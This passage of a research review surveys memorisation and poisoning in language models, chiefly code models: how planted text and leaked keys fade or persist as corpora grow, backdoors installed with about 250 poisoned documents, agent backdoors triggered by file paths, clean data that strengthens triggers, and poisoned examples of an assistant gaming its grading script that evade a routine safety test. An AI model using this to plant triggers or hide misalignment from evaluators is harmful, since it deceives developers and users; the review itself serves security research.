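The finished model had not memorised the texts when they appeared only in the first quarter of the training run. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more of them, and more were extractable, than when the copies were spread over the whole run. In snapshots taken every 2,000 steps, memorisation always rose while the model was training on the copies, peaked after the last copy, and then decayed.

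Packing the copies into a quarter of the run also makes them four times as dense, so comparing them with the evenly spread copies mixes the effects of timing and density. Comparing the first and last quarters avoids this problem. Weight decay can't explain all of the difference, since at Hubble's settings more than half of an update made at the end of the first quarter should still have been in the weights when training finished.

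In the runs where Bordt and colleagues scattered copies at random, the effect was smallest for questions whose copies happened to come early, as it was for early examples in Hubble. But the effect was largest for questions whose copies were spread evenly through training, rather than for those whose copies came late. They suggest that spaced repetition helps a model remember. This conflicts with Hubble less than it seems to, because the copies of their late questions came late only on average, and by chance, whereas every copy in Hubble's last-quarter run fell in the final 25 billion tokens.

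Wei and colleagues advise developers to put sensitive data early in training, but JetBrains made the last of its three passes over Mellum 2's raw code in the final phase of pretraining. This makes sense for a developer who wants the model to retain code and be good at it, but the schedule applies to good and bad files alike. An insecure file in that corpus gets three well-spaced exposures, with little training after the last one to erase it.

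Each extra pass over the training data also repeats every duplicate. In three passes, a model trains three times on a file that occurs once, but thirty times on a script that ten programmers have pasted into their own projects, unless somebody removes the duplicates. Public code contains a great many such copies.

Putting sensitive data early in training also requires the developer to know which files are sensitive, and a developer who could identify the insecure files would do better to delete them. Order makes little difference to a common insecure pattern, because it appears in every phase that contains code.

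### How many copies before a model recites

The experiments so far mostly measure small shifts in probability. A leaked key does harm only if the model writes it out, and that takes more copies. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens of educational web pages and out-of-copyright books. The books included groups of 500 long passages, with every passage in a group appearing the same number of times, from 1 to 128. They gave each model the start of a passage and compared its continuation with the original.

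Substantial word-for-word recall began at about 64 copies for the smallest model, 32 for the middle one and 16 for the largest. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a quarter as many copies as the 1-billion-parameter model. The reduction in Hubble was similar, although the two experiments used different texts and measures.

The main score is the length of the longest sequence of words that the model's text and the original share in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, as a fraction of the original's length. Unrelated passages score about 0.18. The smallest and largest models both scored 0.18 to 0.19 after eight copies, and 0.52 and 0.89 respectively after 64. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 without an error for 46 of the 500 passages it had seen 32 times, and for 248 of those it had seen 128 times.

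From this trend, Xu and colleagues extrapolate that a 70-billion-parameter model might memorise a passage after only two or three exposures. That would be alarming for leaked keys, but the estimate deserves little weight because it extends a trend from three models to one nearly nine times larger than any they trained. They also kept the corpus at 83 billion tokens, so tokens per parameter fell from about 83 for the smallest model to 10 for the largest. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same corpus would get barely more than one token per parameter, against about 210 for the real Llama 3 model of that size. The thresholds of 64, 32 and 16 exposures therefore apply to that corpus, and a larger one should raise them.

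*Apertus* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports a test at that scale in which the developers planted passages from books 1 to 128 times. Their 70-billion-parameter model recited none of the passages better than unrelated text. But they had trained it with Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the error calculation so that the model can't learn a passage as an unbroken sequence. Xu and colleagues found that the same method greatly reduced recall in their own models without any change to the corpus, so the Apertus result provides little evidence about dilution.

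*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) covers rarer texts. Of the sequences that a public model with 6.9 billion parameters had memorised, 94% occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. Huang, Yang and Potts conclude that a model can reproduce a sequence verbatim only after a fair amount of repetition. Repetition is not the only factor, though. *Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined memorised sequences in the same family of models and classed about 79% of them as low in redundancy, meaning that few of their tokens were predictable from the rest. Random keys are an extreme example of low redundancy.

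A model that fails to recite a text may also have learned a lot about it. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues placed the repeated text 4,000 tokens into the model's input, after unrelated book text that changed from copy to copy. Recall stayed at the level of unrelated passages even after 128 copies. Yet the 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity on the repeated text fell from 82 after one copy to 3.6 after 128, which means it had become much better at predicting the text. A key halfway down a long file might behave in the same way. The usual test, which prompts the model with the preceding line and checks whether it produces the key, could fail even though the model makes the right characters far more probable than chance.

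### When the number of copies grows too

In all these experiments, the number of copies stays fixed while the corpus grows, as the dilution argument's second premise assumes. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the number of copies grows too. They trained language models on strings of symbols from artificial languages with fixed grammatical rules. In one of these languages, some strings are much more common than others, so a larger sample contains more repeats. They compared samples of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 strings.

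Whether memorisation rose or fell depended on how Ghosh and colleagues defined it. Larger samples led to more memorisation if a string counted as memorised whenever the model predicted it well enough. But the model also got better at predicting strings it had never seen, because it was learning the rules. Ghosh and colleagues therefore prefer a stricter definition, in which a string is memorised only if the model predicts it better than it ever could by learning from all the other strings. By that definition, memorisation fell as the samples grew.

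The stricter definition makes sense for a leaked key, since nobody can work out one company's key from another's. It would be misleading for insecure patterns, because a programmer who accepts a concatenated query has a vulnerable program whether the model recalled that query or composed it from general knowledge of how people write queries. The relevant measure is how readily the model produces the query, and it did so more readily after training on more of the same data. The samples were tiny and the model trained on them many times, so the experiment illustrates the distinction better than it predicts the effect of training on a trillion-token corpus.

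Large corpora do seem to become more repetitive as they grow. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared 192 million educational web pages by meaning, after exact and near copies had been removed. In samples of moderate size, the similarity between each page and its nearest neighbour rose at a steady, predictable rate. At hundreds of billions of tokens, it rose much faster. They also found that small models respond mainly to shared words, while more capable ones begin to treat texts with the same meaning as repeats of each other.

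If code behaves in the same way, a larger corpus contains more programs that do the same thing in different words, and a larger model is more likely to learn from them as though they were copies. This would help models learn parameterised queries from many sources, but it would help them learn concatenated queries just as well.

### Secrets, templates and near-twins

None of these researchers planted insecure code, and Xu and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their findings hold for code. A follow-up, *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), comes closer by comparing ordinary left-to-right training with the fill-in-the-middle format common in coding models. It uses matched models with 3 billion parameters, trained on about 103 billion tokens, but the planted texts are again books.

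Each of Hubble's invented biographies ends with a random identification string, which makes them more like the warehouse key than some of the other planted texts. Given the rest of the biography, the models could often generate this string and could also pick it from a list of candidates, but they could not produce it from the person's name alone. So models do memorise random strings, at least with enough copies, and whether an attacker can extract one depends on how much of the surrounding text they already have. Someone with the rest of the warehouse script would have a good chance of extracting the key.

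There is probably no single threshold at which a model memorises a key, either. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted secrets of 1, 8 or 32 tokens in the pretraining data of a 1-billion-parameter model and repeated them 1, 4 or 16 times. How much leaked depended on whether the secret consisted of random tokens, rare tokens or tokens to which a model assigned a low probability in that position.

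How well a model memorises a secret may also depend on the other secrets in the corpus. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments with planted strings that keep one set of secrets fixed and vary the others. Adding more secrets earlier in training can change how well a model memorises a given one, even if the number and position of that secret's copies stay the same. Wei and colleagues had looked for interference in Hubble and found very little, but they checked whether books affect biographies, or biographies affect test questions, and not whether one biography's secret affects another's. A larger crawl of public code brings in many more keys, so how well a model memorises a key that appears once may depend on the size of the corpus.

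Scale is another reason for caution. Hubble's larger corpus is a thirtieth the size of Llama 3's, and commercial training can also use much larger batches. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on the same number of tokens in larger batches recited more, especially passages with more than 32 copies. Their largest batch was 2 million tokens, while a full batch for Mellum 2 held about 33.6 million. Larger batches may therefore counteract the forgetting that larger corpora favour, but nobody has measured the two effects together at commercial scale.

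Hubble's most useful evidence on insecure patterns was accidental. One of its planted test sets, made of sentences with missing words, contained groups of questions that share a first sentence. Random assignment split these groups, so a question left out of the corpus might have a close variant that appeared there 16 times. The standard models answered almost none of these questions correctly, while the perturbed models answered more than half correctly, including questions that had never appeared in training. Wei and colleagues reasonably excluded this test set from the study of dilution, because a model could have seen relevant text even for a question with zero copies in the corpus.

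Insecure code nearly always has close variants in the corpus. A particular concatenated query may never appear there, while thousands of similar queries do. The biographies show a milder version of this overlap. After training on the planted ones, models also gave a higher probability to invented biographies they had never seen, because all of them follow one template. When Wei and colleagues replaced the exact copies of each biography with paraphrases, the 8-billion-parameter model could still pick the right personal detail from a list in 89% of cases, compared with 100% with exact copies.

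Memorising a text can also hurt a model's performance on a nearly identical one. Another of Hubble's test sets consists of pairs of sentences that differ by a word or so, which reverses the correct answer. Wei and colleagues planted one sentence from each pair, and the models then did worse on the other sentence than on sentences unrelated to anything they had seen. A vulnerable line of code and its repaired version often form a similar pair, since a small edit can determine whether the code is secure.

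## Poisoning experiments: when a fixed number of documents is enough

Planted passages and test questions fade when the corpus grows and the model does not, but backdoors appear to behave differently. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents could install a backdoor in a model with 600 million parameters and in one with 13 billion, although the larger model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. If attackers need a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the corpus, a larger corpus is no protection. It may even help attackers, because a wider crawl gives them more places to publish.

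### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on the Chinchilla-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus, and trained three models for each combination.

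Every poisoned document contained the same unusual string followed by gibberish. To test for the backdoor, Souly and colleagues gave each model the beginnings of ordinary documents, with and without the string, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the string raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

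The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the Chinchilla-optimal corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest. The largest model's corpus contained one poisoned document per billion tokens on average.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using published snapshots from different points in its training. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The amount of clean text that came first made no difference. Four fully poisoned batches were enough whether Pythia had trained on 35,000 clean batches or 142,000.

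The pattern held in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and mixed the poisoned examples with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean ones. The amount of clean data hardly mattered. They fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, but any formula that fits this well would have to be nearly as flat over this range. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more examples, between 50 and 90, to learn the switch to German, but the range was again similar for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

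### What later clean training removes

In most of these runs the poison was spread over the whole of training, which left little time for forgetting. On average, only 0.4% of the run remains after the last of 250 randomly placed documents, compared with about 8% after the last of 12 copies of a test question.

When Souly and colleagues stopped the poison early and continued with clean data, the backdoors weakened. In Pythia, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 lowered it about as much as going from 10 to 100. How fast it fell also depended on how they had mixed in the poison, for reasons they could not explain. In the Llama experiment, 100,000 clean examples after the poison brought the success rate close to zero. The premise that later updates overwrite earlier ones therefore holds for backdoors too, though the overwriting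 can be slow.

Data that contradicted the behaviour worked much faster. After about 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to German less than 30% of the time. Pythia's rate fell almost to zero after 2,000 examples. But Souly and colleagues knew which behaviour to train against, unlike a developer who is unaware of a backdoor.

Ordinary post-training can leave a backdoor intact. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus so that an agent would run an attacker's command when a certain kind of file path appeared in a request. They then turned the models into agents with three stages of clean post-training. The backdoor emerged only after the first stage, which taught the models the format of an agent's conversations. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters,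 the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of test prompts after the first stage and on 92.7% after the last.

### Why the conflict with dilution is smaller than it looks

In the main comparison, model size increased with corpus size. The table shows the backdoor results of Souly and colleagues alongside the test-question results of Bordt and colleagues.

| Planted material | Model size | Tokens per parameter | Result |
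|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, 250 documents | 600M to 13B | 20 | Works at every size |
| Backdoor, 250 documents | Fixed at 600M or 2B | 10 to 40 | Works throughout |
| Test questions, 4 copies | 124M to 774M | 20 | Advantage rises from 6 to 16 points |
| Test questions, 12 copies | Fixed at 124M | 40 to 300 | Advantage falls from 18 points to about zero |

Neither experiment shows dilution when the model and corpus grow together. For a model of fixed size, the experiments cover different ranges. Souly and colleagues varied the data only fourfold and stopped at 40 tokens per parameter, where the fall in the last row begins, so they have no results from the range in which Bordt and colleagues saw models forget test questions. The smallest Llama 3 model, at about 1,900 tokens per parameter, is far outside the range of the backdoor experiments.

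Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, and that this offsets the extra clean data. The results of Hu and colleagues fit that explanation. They varied only the size of the model, keeping the corpus and the share of poison fixed, and the success rate rose from 13.1% with 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. Some of this difference may come from post-training, since Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through it.

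Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when model size was held fixed, both in Pythia and in fine-tuning. But those runs were short or included poison throughout, so the model had little time to forget it.

For planted text, 250 documents is not a small number either. In Hubble, 256 copies gave perfect scores even with the smaller model and the larger corpus, and dilution affected texts with far fewer copies. These results are consistent with an attack that fails with 100 documents and works with 250.

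The poisoned documents may also have been unusually easy to learn from. Each of the 250 taught the same short rule with different gibberish, so the model had no passage to memorise and could learn a little more of the rule from every document. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a more complicated behaviour needs more documents. The agent backdoor is weak evidence that it does. When Hu and colleagues used a rare string as the trigger, the attack worked on only 10.5% of prompts in their largest model, even though the corpus contained about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. The comparison is rough because the agent also went through post-training and had to respond to the string inside other material.

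Another advantage of a rare trigger is that no clean document contains it. Poisoned documents supply 100% of its occurrences in a corpus of any size, so clean text never teaches the model a different continuation. This agrees with the theory, but Souly and colleagues didn't test it by adding clean documents that contained the trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) provides the nearest contrast. It describes attempts to shift a model's preference between named entities by planting public discussion. The effect was gradual in a model with 65 million parameters, where the preference shifted by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. If the corpus stayed the same size, these results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share,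 but they look more like competition between opposing texts than an on-off switch.

The pass mark may also hide some dilution. The 100- and 250-document runs establish only that the number needed lies between the two. It could have grown by up to 2.5 times while the Chinchilla-optimal corpus grew about 22 times, which is consistent with growth slightly slower than the cube root of the corpus. If that continued up to 15 trillion tokens, an attacker would need about 800 documents, which is still very few. The learning curves for different model sizes were also similar throughout training, which suggests that any such growth was smaller. Growth in proportion to the corpus is ruled out, at least in this range, because the largest model would then have needed more than 2,000 documents.

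The data therefore support two explanations for the apparent conflict, the growth of the model and the limited range of tokens per parameter. The simple rule and the lack of a competing continuation are also plausible explanations, but they still need to be tested directly.

### When clean data makes the poison work

So far, clean data has either weakened a backdoor or had no effect on it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can also create one.

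Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. Earlier research had found that a model can still pick up a trait from such data if a copy of the same model wrote it. But when they fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German.

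They then added lists that the model had written for other users, without the instruction about German. With 100,000 of these clean lists, the new model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training was not the reason. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

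The effect also appeared without a hidden signal from a teacher model. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for a bird's name from a user called Michael, each answered with a nineteenth-century name no longer in use. Adding 20,000 similar requests from other users, answered with current names, raised the share of nineteenth-century-sounding answers to Michael's other questions from 8.1% to 71.9%. The AI judge that scored the answers was lenient. When a human rater audited answers from a second model, the rater found a coherent nineteenth-century persona in only 55.5% of those the judge had counted.

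Another experiment measured misalignment, meaning harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the grading of its task, under an instruction that passing the grading script was its only goal. After training on 970 of these, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When Clarke and colleagues replaced four fifths of the examples with clean ones, leaving 194 poisoned, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction the rate stayed at 4.5%, so a routine safety test would have shown nothing unusual.

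### Why the clean data has to be similar

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing numbers) and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for the trait. Let t be the part that the fitted model assigns to the task and g the part it assigns to the name. With p poisoned examples and m clean ones, fitting means minimising

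p(1 − t − g)² + (a + m)t² + cg²

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The constants a and c represent the cost of moving away from the original model, and c is much larger because a name is a small part of the prompt. Each clean example contains the task without the trait, which makes it more costly to assign the trait to the task. The solution is

g = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + m))

Clarke and colleagues illustrate it with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, g is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises g to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76. Clean data about something else does not count towards m, so adding it leaves g at about 0.03.

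The results mostly match the last prediction. When general instructions and answers replaced all the clean number lists, the model stopped answering in German. When they replaced half of the lists, the rate of German answers fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the replacement answers. In the misalignment experiment, the rate was 15.7% when the clean examples were of the same kind as the poison, 8.8% when they were coding exercises, and 6.0% when they were maths problems.

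More clean data did dilute the poison when poisoned examples were scarce. With 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, the highest rates of German answers in two runs were 10% and 24%. With 200,000 clean lists, they were 0% and 2%. Clarke and colleagues connect this with batches that contain less than one poisoned example on average, a case their regression leaves out. The backdoors of Souly and colleagues still worked with much sparser poison, so the limit may be particular to these fine-tuning runs. The regression also does not explain why a second model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the German trait from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

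The finding may also apply to code. If many parameterised queries were added to offset the fifty files that contain the comment `# style: meridian` and concatenated queries, they would be clean examples of the same task without the trigger. They might teach the model to write safe queries in general, but also make the comment a more reliable trigger. This is an inference, since Clarke and colleagues tested neither insecure code nor pretraining, and fine-tuned only two small language models.

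### Poisoned code completion

Insecure code was one of the first targets of research on poisoned language models. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) studied code completion tools trained on 2,800 popular GitHub repositories. Most of their attacks used 800 to 2,400 files, and one variant used 6,000. The poisoned tools made insecure suggestions, such as ECB mode for encryption or an obsolete protocol for secure connections. Schuster and colleagues could also target one project or developer, using features such as a header comment or an imported module's name. In three case studies, the tool's confidence in the insecure option rose from a few per cent to at least 98% in the targeted project, and fell in other projects.

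This is clear evidence that a completion model can learn an insecure choice that depends on its context, but weaker evidence about dilution. The case studies come from attacks that trained a finished model directly on the poisoned files, with no ordinary code to dilute them. Schuster and colleagues also used only one corpus size, which was tiny compared with The Stack v3.

Later attacks are better hidden. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, describe some that rewrite the vulnerable code so that automatic scanners and human reviewers miss it. They distinguish backdoors from poisoning that needs no trigger and acts whenever a programmer starts a particular ordinary task. More secure examples of that task should dilute the triggerless poison, which competes with them as a natural insecure pattern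 does, but a backdoor with a rare trigger faces no such competition.

Yan and colleagues also offer a defence that does not rely on dilution, a scanner that searches a model's completions for recurring vulnerable structures. In a test on 117 models, it identified the poisoned ones with more than 97% accuracy. Users have to choose which kinds of vulnerability to scan for.

These attacks show that models can learn insecure code from a limited set of files, but they do not establish that 250 would be enough when pretraining a modern coding model. Learning to write a safe-looking program with one flaw in the right place is also harder than learning to produce gibberish.

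### Could ordinary insecure code have triggers of its own?

A trigger can exist without anyone planting it. Schuster and colleagues note that some of Python's connection functions used the insecure SSLv3 protocol by default before 2016, and that the protocol is still common in old code. The name of an old library could therefore act as a trigger for the coding practices of its time.

Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 query files in the earlier example import an old database library, and that 180 of those concatenate their queries. Adding 90,000 files with parameterised queries and a newer library would cut the overall rate of concatenation from 40% to 4%, but the rate among files that import the old library would still be 90%. A model that had learned to distinguish the two libraries would write safe queries in most tests and unsafe ones for a programmer maintaining an old system.

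This is an inference from the arithmetic and from experiments with planted data, but those experiments show that a cue can be ordinary. Hu and colleagues used file paths that look harmless, and the backdoor also responded to paths that were not in the poisoned data. The old bird names are a closer parallel, because dated vocabulary led models to adopt a dated manner on other subjects.

Coding style is a less convincing candidate for a trigger. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) reformatted 1,000 programs according to several common Python style guides and asked existing code models to fill in a missing function. The models' output hardly followed the style of the surrounding code. To make style work as a trigger, they first had to train a model to recognise it, then train that model on thousands of examples linking one style to a vulnerability. The test covers only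 formatting, such as spacing and line breaks, so a model might still respond to library names or outdated function calls.

Natural insecure code is also much less uniform than poisoned documents. Poisoned documents consistently repeat one association, whereas old libraries appear in both secure and insecure code, and the insecure code has many different flaws. When Tran and colleagues fine-tuned a model on vulnerable files from public repositories, the rate of vulnerable output rose sharply for one type of weakness and only slightly for another. They attribute the weak results to the small number of such files and the variety of tasks in them. A researcher could test whether a natural cue exists by giving a model the same unfinished function under an old import and a new one, and comparing how often it completes each insecurely.

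## What has been extracted from code models, and how often public code repeats itself

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted text or poisoned documents in the training data. Others have tried to recover ordinary public training code from finished code models. Their results show how much of that code can be recovered word for word in practice, but they are only indirect evidence about dilution, because none of these researchers kept the number of copies of a snippet fixed while varying the size of the corpus.

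### How an extraction test works

As in the planted-text experiments, the researcher gives the model the start of a training passage and compares its continuation with the original. Most tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so each passage gets a single attempt. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes a method that calculates the probability of the model producing the original continuation exactly, which also detects passages that the model would reproduce only some of the time.

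The same paper treats memorisation as broader than extraction. Memorisation includes anything that someone could reconstruct from the model by any means, so extraction rates are lower bounds on how much a model has memorised.

A correct completion can also be misleading, because some continuations, such as the second half of a standard licence notice, are easy to guess. Researchers can control for this by giving the same prompt to a reference model that did not train on the file and counting only the passages that the reference model fails to complete. Most early studies of code models lacked this control.

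### Two early results

In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024) extracted 47% of their test passages from CodeGen-Mono-16B, Salesforce's 16-billion-parameter Python model. This early figure is easy to misread because of how they chose the passages. They cut 150-token passages from Python files with at least five duplicates on GitHub, gave the first 100 tokens of each to a smaller CodeGen model, and sampled 1,000 of the passages it completed correctly. In the test itself, every model got only 50 tokens of context, and the smaller model completed just 30% of the same passages.

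The 47% is therefore a share of passages that programmers had copied repeatedly and that a related model could already reproduce. It would be the same whether one passage in ten or one in ten thousand had met both criteria, so it doesn't show how much of the training data the model retained.

The comparisons within the test are more useful. The largest model reproduced 69% of the passages made up of dictionaries and similar lists of values, compared with 44% of the passages of ordinary program logic. This puts secrets at greater risk, since keys and passwords often appear in such lists.

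The CodeGen models also allow a rough check on overwriting, because Salesforce trained them in stages, first on a mostly English collection, then on code in several languages, and finally on Python. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested each stage on passages from the first collection. The largest model completed 78% of them after the first stage, 35% after the second and 22% after the third. During the third stage, its score on the Python passages rose from 30% to 47%. Later training overwrote exact text, as the dilution argument's third premise says, but it also strengthened the model's memory of text that the training repeated.

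In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had CodeParrot, a Python model with 1.5 billion parameters, generate 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens, prompted only with the marker that begins a document. The outputs contained 40,125 different snippets of at least six lines that also appeared word for word in the training data. There were more snippets than outputs because one output can contain several. When they generated 10 million outputs, the number of different snippets passed 8 million, although each new batch added fewer.

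Much of this text was harmless. In a sample of 381 snippets, 216 contained licence or copyright notices and 129 contained import statements. Another snippet built a database query by pasting in a user's ID, which is the SQL injection weakness again. Yang and colleagues did not count the vulnerable snippets, because vulnerabilities are harder to identify than email addresses or keys. They also had no reference model, so they could not tell whether CodeParrot had memorised that query or composed it from many similar ones.

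Snippets that occurred more often in the training data also occurred more often in the output, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This supports the idea that repetition drives memorisation, but it can't show whether a snippet's count or its share of the training data matters, because within a single corpus a snippet with twice the count also has twice the share.

### Newer models and better controls

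In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) repeated the prefix test on StarCoder2, a family of open code models trained on The Stack v2. They drew 1,000 Java passages with more than three duplicates in the training data, but did not require that a model could already recite them. Given 250 tokens, the 15-billion-parameter model completed the next 50 correctly for 54.9% of these duplicated passages. Given 100 tokens, it did so for 45.5%.

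They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 Java files from other repositories, which they had checked for near-copies of the original training data. The next table shows how often the largest model completed passages from these files before and after three passes of fine-tuning.

| Copies in the fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 35.2% |
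| 3 | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 30.0% | 60.9% |

A control is necessary because, as the middle column shows, the model could already complete 30% of the most repeated passages, although it should never have seen the files. Some overlap may have survived the check, and Java is a repetitive language. Licence notices also made up nearly a third of the three-copy passages that Salerno and colleagues classified.

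Even after subtracting this baseline, a second copy raised the gain from about 5 percentage points to 28. These thresholds are far lower than those in the pretraining experiments, probably because the corpus was tiny and the model had just trained on it three times.

Fine-tuning also made the model worse at reproducing its original training data, with the rate falling from 54.9% to 23.5%. In the tests with shorter prompts, nearly all of the drop came in the first pass over the new files. This is strong evidence that later training can make exact text harder to extract, even with only 20,000 files, which is very little compared with The Stack v2. It is weaker evidence that the text is gone, since a different prompt might still recover it.

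Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, fine-tuned six code models on recent Python repositories and found that the models memorised frequent, predictable snippets most. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise unusual text most, but they measured something different. They subtract what a reference model could predict, whereas Catal and colleagues count every correct completion as memorised, which favours text that is easy to guess.

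Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) use the best control so far in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. They tested open models whose developers had published copies from different points in training, including the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3. They compared the copy from the end of a late training stage with a reference copy from just before that stage. They sampled functions of 10 to 50 lines from the data used in that stage, whether or not they were duplicated, and kept those with meaningful logic.

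The later copy of OLMo-3 reproduced 1.6% of one set of Python functions almost word for word, but the earlier copy already reproduced 1.2%. Functions that only the later copy could reproduce made up 0.5% of the set, and between 0.3% and 1.0% across all the models and languages. This is a much better estimate of how often a model memorises an arbitrary function than 47% is, although it covers only code from late in training, which the model had little time to forget. Some of that code had also appeared in earlier training, and anything the model memorised then would count towards the earlier copy's figure.

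Meeus and colleagues also looked for functions that a model had reproduced with different text. A coding agent wrote ten sets of inputs for each function, ran the original and the model's version, and compared their behaviour. OLMo-3 32B reproduced another 1.0% to 3.4% of functions in this way, depending on the language and dataset. Its versions of these functions behaved like the originals in at least 80% of cases, while the reference model's versions did not. In one example, the model rewrote a function completely but kept its hard-coded values for particular cities.

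A vulnerable function could survive in the same way, and a word-for-word test would miss it. Meeus and colleagues caution that the later copies had also trained on other code, so some of the difference may reflect better programming ability.

### What ordinary users receive

Extraction tests use prompts that most programmers would never type. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) describes tests closer to everyday use, in which GPT-4 wrote Java methods that also existed in open-source projects. The chance of getting a copy from a single request was low, but it could rise as more of the surrounding class matched the original.

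When someone works on a fork (a copy of a whole project) or on code pasted from elsewhere, their editor gives the model the same context that a researcher would use in an extraction test. If the original function was vulnerable, the model is more likely to reproduce it for them than for other users.

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models reproduce code more readily than prose in response to ordinary requests. These reproductions include common idioms as well as rare memorised text, so they do not measure memorisation alone.

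None of these tests shows how often users receive insecure code. A model can reproduce thousands of secure functions, or write an insecure query that matches no training file. Measuring that risk requires giving models ordinary programming tasks and checking whether the code they write is secure.

### Accidental and deliberate disclosure of secrets

How often models disclose credentials depends heavily on whether anyone is trying to extract them. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Rabin, McGregor and Judd, 2025) tested two releases of an earlier OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. It measured accidental disclosure by giving the models ordinary programming and mathematics tasks and searching the answers for email addresses, phone numbers and secret keys from the training data. For deliberate extraction, it used code from the training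 data with the sensitive part hidden.

When each prompt was tried ten times, the older model accidentally disclosed something sensitive on 0.54% of the ordinary tasks, and the newer one on 0.10%. None of these disclosures was a secret key. Deliberate extraction worked on 2.41% of prompts with the newer model, 29% more than with the older one. Each category had at most a few dozen successes, so small differences between the releases mean little.

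The increase is surprising because the newer training data had been cleaned more thoroughly, and 65% fewer of its code files contained secret keys. With the most effective type of prompt, the newer model still disclosed keys at a higher rate. Rabin and colleagues conclude that having fewer secrets in the data does not by itself reduce the risk of exposure. But they tested each model on the secrets that remained in its own training data, so the result shows that the remaining secrets are no safer. The secrets that cleaning removed can no longer leak from that source, and with 65% fewer files containing keys, the rate would have to almost triple before the total number of exposed keys went up.

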